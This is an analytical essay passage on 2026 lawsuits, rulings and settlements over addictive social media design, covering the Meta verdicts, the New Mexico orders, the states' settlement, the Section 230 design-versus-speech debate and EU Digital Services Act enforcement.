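Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed by a post can therefore sue its author, but generally not the platform that hosts it.

In 2026, plaintiffs got past this barrier by suing over how platforms were built. In March, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so a feed never ends. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, as defendants.

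The jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury did not have to find that either company meant to harm her. California allows punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the punitive damages could also rest on disregard of a known danger, without any intent to harm.

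Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta argues that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. That is a reasonable point about teenagers in general, but the jury had to decide what contributed to one woman's illness. The appeal may influence many of the thousands of similar lawsuits still pending.

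### Pollution in New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled people in New Mexico about the safety of its platforms. Jurors had to decide how many under-18s used the platforms because they lacked proper information about the risks, or would have stayed away if given it. They counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

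Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a separate trial without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. In August he ruled against Meta in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). Meta had itself compared the case to one against a polluting factory, arguing that a court can make the factory stop its emissions and repair the damage but cannot demolish it. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He held that the harm was public because it also burdened schools, hospitals and the police.

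Meta pointed out that many other things make teenagers unhappy and that other apps are more popular. In one survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The judge answered that something can be a cause of harm without being the only one. He also borrowed a rule from injury law, which holds a person who hurts someone unusually fragile responsible for the full injury. Under that rule, Meta was responsible for the full harm it caused even if New Mexico's teenagers were already vulnerable.

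Under this approach, a court doesn't have to divide an outcome precisely between design and other causes, which no experiment can do when the causes interact. The court still needs evidence that the platforms made a difference. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, testified that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11–17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. He used a 2023 state survey, adjusted for other influences it recorded, and drew on published research. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought their test was too narrow and preferred to weigh all the evidence together.

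Ward's estimate deserves more caution than the judge gave it. Teenagers may turn to social media because they are unhappy, and a single survey cannot easily separate this from harm that social media causes. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, so to connect the harm to Meta, the judge relied partly on school staff, who said Instagram caused them more trouble than other apps.

### What the order left alone

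Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, and change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Meta's child-safety failures will cost it another $567 million* (2026). These users may spend at most 90 hours a month on the two platforms combined, or about three hours a day. Meta must stop most notifications to them overnight and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It may not recommend children's accounts to adults.

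At the start of the second trial in May, the state's lawyers sought fundamental changes to Meta's apps and algorithms, according to DRG News (2026). Biedscheid declined to order changes to recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, citing free speech, technical difficulty and competition. The ban on recommending children's accounts affects which people Meta's software suggests, but the order does not change how it ranks posts. A 15-year-old may therefore spend less time on a feed that still puts the most engaging posts first.

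The restraint is striking because the judge had found that engagement-maximising algorithms were part of the problem. He had also heard expert testimony from Arvind Narayanan that Meta could build them differently, by giving safety more weight when ranking posts, asking users more often what they value, and measuring that value over longer periods. In a 2023 essay, Narayanan had stressed how little control engineers have over an algorithm's effects. That is compatible with his testimony, because a company can choose what its software optimises for without being able to foresee all the results.

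The other changes may be difficult to make because most depend on knowing users' ages. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that a federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13, including the data needed to check their age. Meta has said it will appeal.

### The states' trial and settlement

A larger case opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. A coalition of 29 states accused Meta of deliberately designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use among young people. Mekelburg (2026), in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*, reported that Meta put the maximum penalty at $1.4 trillion, while a lawyer for California suggested about $193 billion.

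The jury never reached a verdict. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day, which made it enforceable in court. Florida refused to join and is still suing, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts" in a post quoted by Orlando Weekly.

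Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Even the full $17.1 billion would cost Meta only about 0.9% of that revenue each year. Rossini (2026) makes a similar comparison in her title, *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. Anyone who thinks Meta should answer for what it earned from the harm would need to know how much of its revenue came from teenagers' compulsive use, which can't be worked out from the total.

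Meta has six months to change its products, so teenagers should see the changes by early 2027. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes a two-hour daily limit, stricter than New Mexico's, and an overnight block, both of which parents can lift.

The settlement also goes further than New Mexico's order on ranking. According to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, young users will be able to choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation, and an independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information. But Meta can keep personalised ranking for everyone who does not choose that feed. The 2023 experiment on X also suggests that switching personalised ranking off may not undo its earlier effects.

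### What the internal documents proved

The New Mexico ruling quotes internal documents that show what Meta wanted and knew. A research presentation from May 2020 described approval as a "huge" reward for teenagers and said that comments, likes and notifications kept them coming back. One graphic linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. This is good evidence that Meta's purpose was engagement. The same presentation explained that the parts of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight are still developing in teenagers, which left them "very vulnerable".

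Other documents show that Meta knew of harm. In August 2022 its staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. An internal test in June 2019 found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who befriend children in order to abuse them) belonged to teenagers. The software recommended accounts like those a user already followed, so it recommended children's accounts to groomers. Nobody has suggested that Meta wanted groomers to find children.

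Biedscheid concluded that Meta "knowingly designed" its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. New Mexico's nuisance law does not require a company to have wanted the harm. The state's nuisance statute requires knowledge, but its older common law does not.

The recommendations to groomers were a side effect under Duff's test, because the plan would not have failed without them. Late-night use is harder to classify. Meta wanted teenagers to spend more time on its apps, and an hour on Instagram at two in the morning adds to that time but also takes an hour from sleep. Meta could say it would have been equally happy with an extra hour in the afternoon. That defence is weaker if staff measured the late-night hours, knew how those hours affected teenagers, and kept sending the notifications that caused them.

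The Oakland trial might have tested whether Meta intended compulsive use, but the settlement ended it before the jury could decide. In opening statements, the states' lawyer said that Meta had hidden what it knew and put profits ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry (Law360, *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*). A whistleblower then testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to prioritise children's safety (Law360, *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*). Even if he did, failing to act on warnings is different from wanting the harm.

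Lies are easier to prove than an intent to harm, because lawyers can compare what a company told the public with what its own documents say. In a separate case over data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, a New Mexico jury later found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The state has asked for a penalty of $35–40 billion. But a company can avoid liability for deception by promising less, without making its product safer.

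### Whether claims about design are claims about speech

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick argues in *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that the verdicts will make Section 230 useless. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He thinks nobody would become addicted or sue, because the features do harm only through the posts they deliver. A lawsuit over the features is therefore really about what users posted, he argues. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory". Every forum has to put its posts in some order, and if any order can count as a defective design, small websites could face lawsuits they can't afford to defend.

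New Mexico's lawyers answered that they had deliberately not sued Meta as a publisher. In a presentation, the New Mexico Department of Justice said the state's complaint concerned Meta's own conduct "in designing and maintaining its products". Biedscheid agreed, citing a Nevada ruling that TikTok's alleged duty was to provide a reasonably safe app, separate from any duty to edit or remove users' videos. He also cited a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Snapchat had built the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on what anyone else had posted.

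Masnick's thought experiment shows that the posts are necessary for the harm, but not that the design contributes nothing. Section 230 protection depends less on what caused the harm than on what the law would require of the company. A better test is whether the company could comply without considering the content of any post. Meta can stop notifications at midnight whatever the posts are about, but it could not stop its ranking from favouring cruel posts without first deciding which posts are cruel.

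By this test, most requirements in New Mexico's order concern design, and Biedscheid had reason to be more careful about ranking. Goldman's objection still has merit for a feature like infinite scroll, which determines how users see posts but works the same way whatever the posts contain.

In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in the case of a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's speech, did not protect them. This helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, but it also lets platforms argue that the First Amendment protects the recommendations as their own speech. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had said that choosing and arranging posts can be protected expression, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond only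 to users' behaviour, as engagement rankings nearly do.

The design theory therefore offers little help to the target of a pile-on, because her injury comes from what people wrote to her. She can sue anyone who threatened or defamed her, if she can identify them, but she would find it much harder to show that the ranking injured her independently of their words.

### The European duty to reduce risk

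The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design or from how people use them. These include foreseeable harm to children, mental health and public debate. Platforms must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing their algorithms, and must pay for independent audits. The European Commission can enforce these duties before any victim sues, and it does not have to prove that anyone intended harm or that a particular person suffered it.

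The Act covers risks from how people use a platform, so a company cannot dismiss pile-ons by saying that its users wrote the messages. The Act also weakens the incentive to avoid research, because failing to look for risks breaks the law. It requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user, much as the American settlement does for teenagers.

The Commission has used these powers against addictive design, but slowly. In February 2026, two years after opening its investigation, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Act. It said infinite scroll could push users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

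Preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram followed in July. According to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026), the Commission wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and Meta risked a fine of up to $12 billion if it did not. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that the Commission also objected to notifications and personalised recommendation algorithms. Biedscheid left largely the same features alone a month later.

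In November the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed. It said the recommendation algorithm risked drawing children and vulnerable users into harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate". An American court would have found it much harder to act on this kind of complaint, because it is partly about what the posts contain.

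These powers are broad, and the Act does not define how much risk is too much, so a company may not learn that it has done too little until the Commission tells it so. A regulator that can object to a feed's effect on public debate could also push platforms to hide lawful opinions. The fines go to the public budget, so anyone harmed by a feed would have to seek compensation separately.

The legal regimes rest on different ideas of responsibility.

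| Regime | What the claimant or regulator must show | Why the company must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles negligence claim | A lack of reasonable care that was a substantial factor in one person's harm | It was careless |
| New Mexico consumer law | Misleading statements or omissions about risk | It misled its users |
| New Mexico public nuisance | A substantial contribution to a public harm, plus knowledge under the statute | It contributed to the damage and must help repair it |
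| States' settlement with Meta | Nothing, since Meta admitted no wrongdoing | It agreed to |
| Digital Services Act | A systemic risk that the platform failed to assess or reduce adequately | Its size and role give it a duty to prevent harm |

None of them requires proof that a company wanted the harm. They also leave Thompson's question about individuals mostly unanswered, because each is directed at the company. Meta will pay with its shareholders' money, though some of them bought their shares long after the decisions in question, and the managers who made those decisions may have left.
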